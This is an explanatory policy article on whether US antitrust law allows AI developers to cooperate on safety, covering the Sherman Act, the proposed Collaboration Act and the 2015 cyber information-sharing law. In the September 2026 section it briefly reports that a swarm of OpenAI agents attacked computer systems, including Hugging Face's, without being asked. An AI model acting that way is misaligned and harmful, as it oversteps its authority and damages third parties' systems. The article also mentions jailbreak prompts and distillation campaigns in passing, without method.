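# Which AI safety agreements should a statutory antitrust exemption cover?

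## Why is it hard to separate safety cooperation from collusion?

Antitrust law protects competition between companies, mainly by forbidding rivals to agree on prices, divide up customers or hold back supply. The central US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete hard, but they also want to cooperate on safety by warning each other of accidents, testing each other's models and perhaps slowing down together. Some of that cooperation may violate the Sherman Act. Congress could remove the risk with an antitrust exemption, a statutory rule that specified conduct does not violate the antitrust laws, as it has done for farm cooperatives and insurers, among others. Such an exemption is hard to write for AI safety because an agreement to be careful can have the same terms as an agreement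 to stop competing, and sometimes a single agreement does both.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Act prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, those words would outlaw most business partnerships, and since 1911 the Supreme Court has read them to cover only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove both that an agreement exists and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

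An agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't have to be written or signed. Courts look for a shared commitment, which they may infer from meetings, messages and behaviour. A company that acts alone is outside section 1, however much its decision reduces supply. If Anthropic tests a new model, dislikes the results and shelves it, it has agreed with nobody. If OpenAI sees this and decides for its own reasons to take longer too, that is parallel conduct, which is lawful by itself. It becomes an agreement once one company holds back on the understanding that the other will. Companies can reach that understanding without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter proposing restrictions on how other cinemas could show their films. The letter named all the distributors, so each knew that the others had the same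 proposal, and each adopted it in substance. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy among the distributors without proof that any of them had spoken to another.

A promise in OpenAI's charter shows how close safety cooperation can be to collusion. The company says it will stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work) before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, observes that a bare promise to stop competing might pass as a unilateral act. But the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's assistance, and the charter provides for case-by-case agreements. The promise might then become an agreement with a competitor to restrict output.

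Courts judge agreements by one of two main tests. Under the per se rule, some agreements among competitors are illegal, and courts don't examine their effects or the reasons for them. The rule covers price fixing, market division and, in general, bare output restrictions, which are agreements among competitors to produce, develop or release less, or later, than each would alone. Courts treat output like price because restricting output raises prices. If every baker in a town agrees to bake fewer loaves, bread gets more expensive even if the bakers never discuss its price.

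Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, the case-by-case test in which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition. The defendant can then show a competitive benefit, such as a better product or a lower cost. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Because the court weighs only effects on competition, AI developers cannot justify a safety agreement simply by showing that it saves lives.

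An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. In the textbook example, the seller of a shop promises not to open a rival shop next door for two years, because otherwise nobody would pay for the customers' goodwill. That promise would be illegal per se on its own, but because it is attached to the sale, courts judge it under the rule of reason and usually uphold it. Similarly, two AI developers who test each other's unreleased models might promise not to use what they learn in their own products. The testing could hardly happen without that promise. A promise to charge the same prices afterwards would not qualify as ancillary, because the testing doesn't depend on it.

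Antitrust law deters violations largely because so many parties can enforce it. The Department of Justice can seek injunctions and, for the worst agreements, prison terms. The Federal Trade Commission can bring its own proceedings, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents. Anyone whom a violation injures in business or property, including a customer who paid too much, can also claim treble damages (three times the proven loss) plus legal fees. A proven overcharge of $200 million therefore becomes a $600 million judgment, and a plaintiff may collect all of it from one participant, who cannot require the others to contribute.

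A sympathetic administration can therefore only partly reassure companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that a statement by federal agencies about their own enforcement plans would not bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law. It also describes company lawyers who will not let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere without a slow legal review. The article, whose writers support a bill on the subject that they helped shape, acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

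### The engineers who would not bid

The case that most directly limits a safety defence involved the National Society of Professional Engineers, which in the 1970s had about 69,000 members, some 12,000 of them consulting engineers. The society's code of ethics forbade them to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and skill before discussing a fee. If they could not agree on one, the client could drop that engineer and start again with another, but could not get prices from two engineers at once.

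When the US government sued the National Society of Professional Engineers over its ban on competitive bidding, the society admitted the ban and defended it on grounds of public safety. It argued that bidding would push engineers to offer deceptively low prices and then skimp on the design, putting the public at risk. The argument has some merit, because clients often cannot judge the quality of a structural calculation, and the people hurt when a bridge fails are seldom the ones who chose the engineer.

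In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's defence that competitive bidding leads to dangerous buildings, without deciding whether it was true. The trial judge had made no findings on the question, and Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, held that none were needed. Under the rule of reason, courts examine how an agreement affects competition. The society argued that competition itself was dangerous, but Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Stevens wrote that the "statutory policy precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad."

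He gave two supporting reasons. First, a free choice among offers tends to improve every part of a bargain, including safety and durability as well as price. Second, an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would have no clear limit, because so many things can hurt somebody, and would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The breadth of the ban also counted against the society, since it covered simple jobs as well as complicated ones, and expert clients as well as novices.

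Under the ruling, an engineer acting alone could still refuse to bid, and a professional body could still adopt ethical rules that regulate and promote competition. Stevens accepted deception as a proper subject for such a rule. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with the result but would not go as far as the Court seemed to in rejecting every ethical rule with an overall anticompetitive effect. Later decisions have mostly followed the majority. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists who jointly withheld X-rays from insurers lost despite arguing that they were protecting patients from bad treatment decisions. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a college sports case, the Court again declined to relax the Act for restraints that supposedly serve important social aims.

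The case for slowing AI development closely resembles the engineers' defence, with release dates in place of bids. Felstead describes developers under so much pressure to ship that they may cut back on safety work, resulting in a race to the bottom. Even if a court fully accepted that account, it would still be an argument that competition causes harm, which Stevens refused to consider. Even a sincere safety motive therefore does not save an agreement that suppresses competition. Just Security reaches the same conclusion about AI, saying that public-safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason.

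The Court's faith in the market arguably suits AI badly, because a buyer may pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes but has little reason to pay more for one that is less useful to a stranger planning a cyberattack. This objection may not persuade a court, however, since a collapsing building also kills strangers and the engineers still lost. AI companies also do compete on safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that recruits often choose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals who lose those recruits become much more interested in the practice.

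Some safety benefits can be restated as competitive ones, which a court can weigh under the rule of reason. Joint testing may produce more reliable models, and a common test may let customers compare products that they could not compare before. A joint delay is much harder to restate this way, because its benefit comes from rivals no longer racing. Developers who want that sort of agreement need to turn to Congress, which can grant an exemption. Stevens said that arguments that an industry is special belong there.

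### The agreements in question

The proposals for cooperation vary a good deal in how much independence each company gives up.

| Kind of agreement | A plain example | The rivalry it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | One developer warns the others of a trick that defeats its models' safeguards | Secrecy about products and plans |
| Joint evaluation | Two developers test each other's models for dangerous behaviour | Surprise, if the models are unreleased |
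| Common capability threshold | All agree to add safeguards once a model can help a novice make a pathogen | The freedom to offer a less restricted product |
| Deployment delay | All agree to give a finished model only to selected security teams for 60 days | The race to reach customers first |
| Coordinated pause | All agree to stop a type of training until they can control the models it produces | The race to build the next model |
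| Compute limit | All agree on a ceiling for the computing power behind any one training run | Investment and scale |
| Staff arrangement | Two developers lend researchers to a joint team and promise not to hire each other's | Pay and job offers |

Developers who share a warning can each still decide how to respond, whereas an agreement to delay deployment or pause commits them to a response. An agreement on a capability threshold falls in between, because it may cover only how to measure a capability or also what each developer must do when a model reaches the threshold.

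Companies have so far kept mostly to milder kinds of safety cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation, which Felstead notes covered only publicly released models, potentially because work on unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention. That explanation is plausible but speculative. Felstead also lists pooling computing power for safety tests, which, unlike a compute limit, gives the participants more capacity.

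The agreements that might do the most for safety are also the most exposed to antitrust challenge. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as an output restriction. Just Security describes a milder case with the same difficulty. An executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Several companies might be willing to give the government longer, but each would fear losing ground to the others while it waited. An agreement would remove that fear by removing some of the competition between them.

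### "We will not release until it is safe"

Suppose two developers adopt that sentence as a joint policy. Each has finished a model, and testers have found that both models give a novice workable instructions for culturing a dangerous virus. The filters that should block such answers fail about one time in ten. The companies agree to hold the models back until the filters work, and release them seven weeks later.

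Two developers can also give a safety reason for a delay that they want for commercial reasons. Suppose each sells a $20 subscription to its current model and plans to spend $3 billion on a successor. If both build one, each will win customers mainly from the other, so both will end up about where they started, but with $3 billion less. If both wait a year, they keep the money, and their users go on paying $20 for an older product. The executives have good reason not to put this motive in writing. They can truthfully say that the new models need more testing, because a new model can always benefit from more testing.

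The sentence could describe either safety cooperation or collusion because it omits the details that would distinguish them: which danger the companies mean, what result would count as safe, who decides, and what happens if one company reaches that result first. An ordinary cartel can be recognized by what its members agree on, since competitors have no innocent reason to agree on the price of bread. AI companies, however, may have a very good reason to agree on when to release a model.

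The effects of a safety agreement are also harder to prove. A court can compare prices before and after a price-fixing agreement. But to judge a safety delay, it would need to know how dangerous the unreleased model would have been, and the companies that agreed to wait hold most of the information about that. The absence of a disaster would not show whether the delay prevented one or was pointless.

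Companies can also have both safety and commercial reasons for the same agreement. In a third version of the story, the virus problem is real, the companies are sincerely worried about it, and the delay also saves each of them $3 billion. Most proposals to slow down together would probably involve both kinds of reason. A statute that protected every agreement with a safety reason would protect the savings as well, but one that excluded every agreement with a commercial benefit would protect almost nothing, since nearly any pause saves somebody money.

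### September 2026

The matter became urgent when the heads of rival companies began publicly discussing a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that developers should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems were starting to speed up the construction of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. His plan had three steps. Anthropic took the first by itself, promising to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and the third was coordination between governments worldwide. He wrote that some of the second step was "legally challenging" and would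 need government support.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold certain safety conversations. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Amodei also distinguished pacing from a halt to training, and in November he repeated that he thought stopping or pausing AI development was both infeasible and undesirable. The distinction matters less in antitrust law than in politics, because an agreement either to slow development or to stop it can be an output restriction.

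Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on 12 September that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. In a post on X two days later, he welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI saw no need to wait for Congress to pass a law or grant "an anti-trust exemption" (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to proceed, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. That step is plainly unilateral, but he also favoured shared industry standards, which no company can adopt alone. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, then said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

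Amodei had treated some of these talks as needing permission, and Altman had said that work could start without it. They may have been speaking of different activities, since neither "pacing" nor "safety conversations" corresponds to a single row of the table above. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers sued on 18 September over what they called an illegal agreement to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the industry's call for an exemption as "a ruse". Four members of Congress had already introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (the Collaboration Act) on 23 July.

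## What would the bill now before Congress protect?

An antitrust exemption has five parts: the problem that companies may tackle together (its subject matter), what they may do about it (the listed conduct), which parties it covers, what conditions they must meet, and which acts stay illegal regardless (the exclusions). For example, a legislature that wanted bakers to cooperate against contaminated flour might write an exemption for flour that could make people seriously ill (the subject matter). Licensed bakers (the parties) could warn each other about a bad batch and withdraw the bread made from it (the conduct), if they first told the health inspector (a condition). They still could not agree on the price of the remaining loaves (an exclusion). A narrow rule in one part can make up for a broad rule in another. An exemption for anything to do with "food quality" would do little harm if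 it allowed only warnings, but a lot if it allowed joint withdrawals.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* contains all five parts in nine pages.

| Part | What the Collaboration Act provides |
|---|---|
| Subject matter | Six covered risks, including theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control |
| Listed conduct | Exchanging information or assistance; agreeing to delay or limit AI |
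| Covered parties | Any "non-Federal entity" |
| Conditions | Good faith, exclusive purpose, internal controls, and advance notice of a delay |
| Exclusions | Price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts, and exchanges of price or cost information |

The bill is least strict about who can use the exemption. It borrows the term "non-Federal entity" from the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 cyber sharing law), which lets companies warn each other about computer attacks. The term covers companies, nonprofits, individuals, and state and local governments, but not foreign powers. A bank or a chipmaker could therefore claim the exemption as readily as OpenAI.

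Senators Adam Schiff (D-CA) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta (R-OH) and George Whitesides (D-CA) introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914, with seven other cosponsors from both parties.

The sponsors' public case for the bill is mostly about China and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs collecting over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fake accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many may have looked like ordinary customers. Developers would have a better chance of seeing the pattern if they could compare their suspicious accounts.

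*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google as an endorser, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It also lists the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The bill's supporters probably want different things from it. Senator Banks, one of its sponsors, said that America "can't afford to lose" the AI race, yet the bill would let American companies agree to slow down.

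### Sharing information and help

Section 3(a)(1), the information track, lets non-Federal entities exchange information about a covered risk or give each other assistance with it. They must act in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with such a risk, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of what they do serves any other purpose. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, and the permitted purposes include evaluation and testing. Two developers could therefore lend each other researchers and computing power to check whether their unreleased models would help someone build a biological weapon, and they would not have to tell the government.

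Suppose Google finds 300 accounts that share a few bank cards and have sent its model thousands of programming problems. It traces them to a Chinese lab and sends the details to OpenAI, which finds 200 similar accounts of its own and closes them. The information track covers Google's message but not OpenAI's decision to close the accounts, which needs no exemption because OpenAI made it alone.

If the two companies instead agree that neither will serve anybody on the combined list, they are doing more than exchanging information. An agreement among firms not to deal with another firm is a group boycott, and the bill excludes boycotts from the information track. Google and OpenAI might defend their ban as a limit on the "use" of AI, which section 3(a)(2) allows, but then they would have to notify the Justice Department before the ban began. The sponsors presumably didn't intend to complicate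 a joint response to distillation, since distillation is their main example. A court might read "boycotting" narrowly to avoid this result, but the bill doesn't define the word.

### Agreeing to hold back

Section 3(a)(2), the delay track, goes much further. It allows non-Federal entities to "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce covered risks by delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. That covers deployment delays and coordinated pauses, and probably compute limits, since a ceiling on computing power limits training. Limiting testing and evaluation can improve safety because some tests are themselves dangerous. For example, developers might want to agree not to let a model practise attacks on realistic computer networks until they can contain it better.

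Before the delay begins, the companies must send the Assistant Attorney General for the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice detailing the specific covered risk and the scope of the proposed restriction. The two developers that held back their models for seven weeks to fix a virus filter would presumably name the danger of biological weapons, identify the models and explain what they were withholding. They could begin the delay the same day, because the bill requires notice but not approval. Companies planning a large merger, by contrast, must notify the government and then generally wait 30 days before completing the deal.

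The Justice Department could use the notice only to seek an injunction, and would have to withhold it from anyone who requested it under freedom-of-information law. Customers waiting for a new model might therefore never learn that its developer had agreed with a rival to hold it back. If they found out and sued, they might be able to obtain the companies' copy of the notice.

The delay track is broader than its sponsors' descriptions suggest. Senator Adam Schiff's office referred to delaying or limiting "the deployment of high-risk AI models", but the text also covers training and development, and it applies to AI in general, as long as the delay is meant to reduce a covered risk. The phrase "frontier model" appears only in the bill's official title. Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, called the bill a "narrowly tailored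 antitrust safe harbor" and did not include agreements to delay in its list of key provisions.

The one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office errs in the other direction. According to the summary, companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires no notice for an exchange of information. Courts start from the words of a statute, so a judge would probably give none of these descriptions much weight.

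Some of the endorsements are also narrower than the bill. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, acknowledged that information sharing between rivals can put competition at risk but called the exemption "well crafted to minimize this concern". Slater's statement, which Banks's office published, did not address agreements to delay.

### What a company would have to prove

A company that receives information or assistance can claim the exemption only if it uses what it receives for a covered security purpose and has reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. OpenAI might satisfy this duty by sharing Google's account details with its security staff but not its sales team. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company claiming it in court must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. Under the bill,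 the information track does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, but the delay track has no such list.

An affirmative defence does not stop anyone from suing. The four consumers who sued in September over an alleged slowdown pact could have filed the same case with the bill in force. If the companies had made such an agreement, they would have needed to have sent notice before it began and to show why they slowed down. If their defence failed, the consumers could still seek treble damages, because the bill preserves private suits over conduct it does not exempt. If it succeeded, the consumers would lose, however much the delay had cost them.

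The bill would also protect companies against many state antitrust claims. Its definition of "antitrust laws", taken from the 2015 cyber sharing law, includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones. The Senate text adds that state laws are consistent to the extent that they do not conflict with federal laws, apparently to include those that differ from federal laws without contradicting them.

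### What changed between June and July

Latta offered an earlier version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Members often try to attach other measures to that bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) had both an information track and a delay track, but it treated agreements to delay much more cautiously than the July bill does.

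| | Latta's amendment, June 2026 | The Collaboration Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that the delay track protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies of delay | Coordinating and making agreements to delay |
| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission | The Assistant Attorney General for antitrust |
| Who may seek an injunction under the text | The Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission | The Attorney General |
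| What defeats the protection, if the companies have proved their defence | A finding by either agency of bad faith or of "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | Proof that the conduct is likely to increase covered risks overall, which allows an injunction but not damages |

Read literally, the June amendment protected companies while they discussed a delay but not when they agreed to one, which was the riskiest step. A plaintiff could have accepted that every meeting was exempt and still sued over the resulting agreement. The companies could reasonably have replied that the amendment required notice of the "proposed coordinated delay", and that Congress was unlikely to require notice of something it meant to leave illegal. But a company considering a pause would not want to depend on that argument when it risked treble damages.

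The sponsors closed this gap in late July. The Congressional Record for 13 July contains an intermediate version, which Schiff and Banks submitted as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. Under that version, notice went only to the Attorney General, but the delay track still would have protected only exchanges. The Collaboration Act, which followed ten days later, would explicitly protect "agreements".

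The change in notice would reduce the Federal Trade Commission's role. The commission could still bring its own antitrust proceedings, in which the companies would have to prove their defence, but it would no longer be told about a delay in advance. The Justice Department apparently could not pass a notice on, because it may use one only to seek its own injunction. Companies would deal with one agency instead of two, which would also mean less oversight on the public's behalf.

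The new injunction test matters more. Under the June amendment, companies would have had no exemption if the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission "determines" that they were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. The wording didn't require a court to agree first. Taken literally, it could have let one agency's decision expose the companies to private damages as well as an injunction, perhaps after a new administration objected to a delay that its predecessor had accepted.

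The phrase "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" was also nearly circular. The Sherman Act already prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, so the amendment would have denied the exemption to any delay that an agency considered the kind of agreement antitrust law forbids, which is the kind companies needed the exemption for.

Section 4(b) of the July bill replaces this with a test based on safety. If the companies fail to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, the Attorney General can seek an injunction under ordinary antitrust law. If they do prove them, harm to competition is no longer enough, and the Attorney General must show that their conduct is nevertheless "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in covered risks. Even that showing removes only the protection against an injunction, so a court could order the companies to stop but not to pay damages.

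Suppose five developers agree to withhold their best hacking models for two years and prove that their only purpose was to keep the models from criminals. The delay costs customers $4 billion, and six months would have been enough for software companies to repair the worst flaws. Under the June amendment, either agency could have objected that the extra 18 months were unreasonable. Under the July bill, it would not matter at this stage that the delay cost $4 billion or that a shorter one would have worked. The Attorney General would need to show, for instance, that defenders would have used the models to fix more flaws than criminals could exploit, or that a foreign lab was about to release an equivalent while American defenders had nothing similar.

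The Antitrust Division would probably find such a case hard to bring. Its lawyers and economists have long experience estimating how agreements affect prices, but here they would have to forecast attacks and accidents, using evidence held mostly by the companies. The word "overall" makes the task harder, because a delay might reduce the danger from biological weapons while increasing the danger from cyberattacks, and the bill gives no method for weighing one against the other.

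Competition would still matter indirectly. The companies bear the burden of proving their purpose, and a delay four times as long as necessary is some evidence that they wanted more than safety. But the excess counts only as evidence of motive. Developers with sincere staff and careful records could needlessly do their customers great harm and keep the exemption, provided that the delay did not make the world more dangerous.

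### Where the bill stands

The House and Senate bills appear to be the same. The official record of H.R. 9914, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives it the same title and length as the Senate text and lists references to the same federal statutes. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Representative George Whitesides's office, describes the provisions in the same words as Schiff's office. The bills may differ slightly in wording but are unlikely to differ in structure.

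Neither bill seems to have advanced beyond committee. The House sent H.R. 9914 to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, lists the Senate bill as in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The sponsors' other route was the defence bill. The Senate ordered the amendment from Schiff and Banks to "lie on the table", which kept it available for a later vote but did not adopt it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, but the word "sought" in the headline suggests that the deal did not hold. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke,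 2026). A month later, members were still fighting over the bill's contents, and Democrats wanted to remove an unrelated provision on weapons technology, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026).

The Trump administration has been hostile to a broader request. Law360, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors. Supporters of the Collaboration Act can reply that its exemption is narrow and covers only listed security risks. But the administration's objection may apply to the Act too, because its delay track would permit a coordinated slowdown if the companies' exclusive purpose were to reduce one of those risks.

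As of early December 2026, the Collaboration Act is still a bill and protects nobody. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed the exemption by then, by itself or as part of another bill, the Act will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

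## What does the 2015 cyber sharing law teach about defining protected information?

The sponsors of the Collaboration Act modelled its information track on the 2015 cyber sharing law, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they warn each other about computer attacks. The 2015 law protects only certain kinds of technical information, such as the address of an attacker's server. The Collaboration Act would protect any information "relating to" a covered risk, which could include a developer's launch plans.

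### The 2014 statement

In the early 2010s some companies would not share details of cyberattacks with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure them with a joint policy statement, saying they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. The law firm Cooley reported in *FTC and DOJ* that the agencies considered such sharing usually good for competition and "very different" from an exchange of prices, output or business plans. For example, a bank can learn which server is attacking a rival without learning what the rival will charge for a mortgage. The statement did not change the agencies' policy, which they had set out in guidance in October 2000.

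The law firm Venable noted in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that the agencies' policy statement gave companies no protection from liability, which was a main reason they supported legislation.

The companies were also worried about more than antitrust. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), described "the specter of litigation" over companies monitoring their own networks as well as sharing what they found. Its bill therefore also dealt with privacy and other kinds of liability. Congress passed a version in December 2015, 20 months after the agencies' statement.

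According to Just Security, the law's antitrust exemption may not have significantly changed what antitrust law permitted, but it made the law much clearer. That clarity would still help an engineer who finds an attack in the middle of the night and wants to know whether they can legally call a competitor.

### What companies may exchange

The exemption is section 104(e) of the law, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. It lets private entities give each other cyber threat indicators, defensive measures, and help with preventing, investigating, or mitigating a cybersecurity threat, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption's limits depend mostly on what those terms mean.

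Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), a cyber threat indicator is information that is necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as a stranger probing a network for weak points
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a security vulnerability
- a security vulnerability, or unusual activity that seems to reveal one
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, such as a fake password-reset email
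- malicious command and control, which includes running somebody else's computer remotely without permission
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it

The Senate committee called this list "exhaustive" and said it essentially limited sharing to attackers' techniques and malicious software. That slightly overstates how narrow the list is, since the last item is a catch-all, though it covers only attributes of a cybersecurity threat. The law defines such a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. In other words, someone may be trying to break into a computer, read or alter its data, or stop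 it from working. An action that only violates a consumer's terms of service doesn't count.

The word "necessary" limits the list further. A bank that reports a fake login page can describe the page and the email that led people to it, but does not need to include the account balances of the customers it deceived. A company must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. The Collaboration Act has neither limit, but it would not override privacy law, because its exemption applies only to antitrust.

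A defensive measure is something a company applies to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or vulnerability, such as a rule that blocks all messages from an attacker's server. It cannot be a counterattack that destroys or substantially harms someone else's system without consent. The exemption covers giving another company such a rule, but it doesn't mention agreements to use one. If one bank sends another a blocking rule, the second bank decides whether to install it.

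The 2015 law defines a cybersecurity purpose as protecting an information system, or the information in it, from a threat or vulnerability. This is where the law fits AI worst, because the definition does not obviously cover protecting the public from what a computer can do.

The 2015 law limits what companies may exchange more strictly than the AI bill does, but it is less strict about their reasons for exchanging it. Its exemption doesn't require an exclusive purpose or expressly put the burden of proving good faith on the company. It can be less demanding about purpose because a list of attacking servers has little use except defence. A developer's test results and product plans have many other uses, so under the AI bill a court would have to rely much more on evidence of the company's motives.

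An engineer can often tell by reading a message whether it contains a cyber threat indicator, but may need a lawyer to tell whether it has an exclusive purpose. Slow legal review is one of the problems the AI bill's supporters want to solve. The disadvantage of a list is that it goes out of date. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), notes that the law does not specifically address AI and that Congress could either add new kinds of attack and defence to the definitions or make the language more general. The Collaboration Act uses general language for the information and a list for the risks.

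### Customer lists and future plans

Section 108(e) of the 2015 law, which appears under *Construction and preemption* in the U.S. Code, lists what the law does not permit. The U.S. Senate bill repeats the first part of that list almost word for word but omits the rest.

| Act or exchange | Does the 2015 law exclude it? | Does the Collaboration Act exclude it from the information track? |
|---|---|---|
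| Price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts | Yes | Yes |
| Exchanges of price or cost information | Yes | Yes |
| Exchanges of customer lists | Yes | No |
| Exchanges of information about future competitive planning | Yes | No |

The older list also applies to everything in the 2015 law, whereas the bill's list applies only to the information track.

Leaving out customer lists could matter a lot. Suppose Anthropic suspects that a Chinese lab is buying access to its models through other companies. It sends Google the names of all 4,000 of its business customers and asks which ones look suspicious. Section 108(e) would rule this out. Under the AI bill, the exchange would be exempt if the companies could prove their defence and Google kept the list away from its sales staff. The fact that Anthropic could have sent only the 40 accounts it had doubts about would matter only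 as evidence of its motives.

Sharing future plans is even more dangerous. Two developers might tell each other which models they will release over the next year, so that both can prepare tests for biological risks. Each would also learn how long it could sell its current model before the other released a better one. Google can restrict access to a customer list, but an executive who approves both safety tests and release dates cannot easily ignore a rival's schedule when choosing Google's own.

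The sponsors may have had good reasons to shorten the list. A distiller's fake account is nominally a customer account, so a ban on exchanging customer lists might have blocked the main use of the bill. Two developers also cannot test each other's unreleased models without revealing something about their future products. Congress could solve both problems by keeping the exclusions but adding exceptions for accounts that companies reasonably suspect and for facts about an unreleased model that a tester needs.

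A company in court would point out that Congress had the longer list in front of it and left two items out, and judges often treat such omissions as deliberate. The company would still have to prove its defence, so the omission does not automatically make these exchanges legal. The Senate committee wrote in 2015 that it did not intend to protect anticompetitive behaviour "under the guise of cybersecurity", and the longer list made that intention easier to enforce.

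### Six AI examples

Nobody wrote the 2015 definitions with AI developers in mind, but the definitions do cover some of what those developers might want to share.

| Information | Does the 2015 exemption protect sharing it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The network address of a server attacking a developer | Yes | It identifies an attack |
| A jailbreak prompt | Sometimes | It depends on what the prompt unlocks |
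| Account patterns in a distillation campaign | Uncertain | Distillation may not be a cybersecurity threat |
| An alert that someone has stolen a model's weights | Yes | It describes stolen information |
| The result of a dangerous-capability test | Usually not | It describes what a model can do, not an attack on a computer |
| A planned release date | No | It is future competitive planning |

The network address is the kind of information Congress had in mind, and the stolen-weights alert is nearly as clear a case. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They are information on a computer, so stealing them is a breach of confidentiality, and the developer can tell its rivals what the thief took and how. The developer could not add the model's planned price, which is unnecessary to the warning and excluded by section 108(e).

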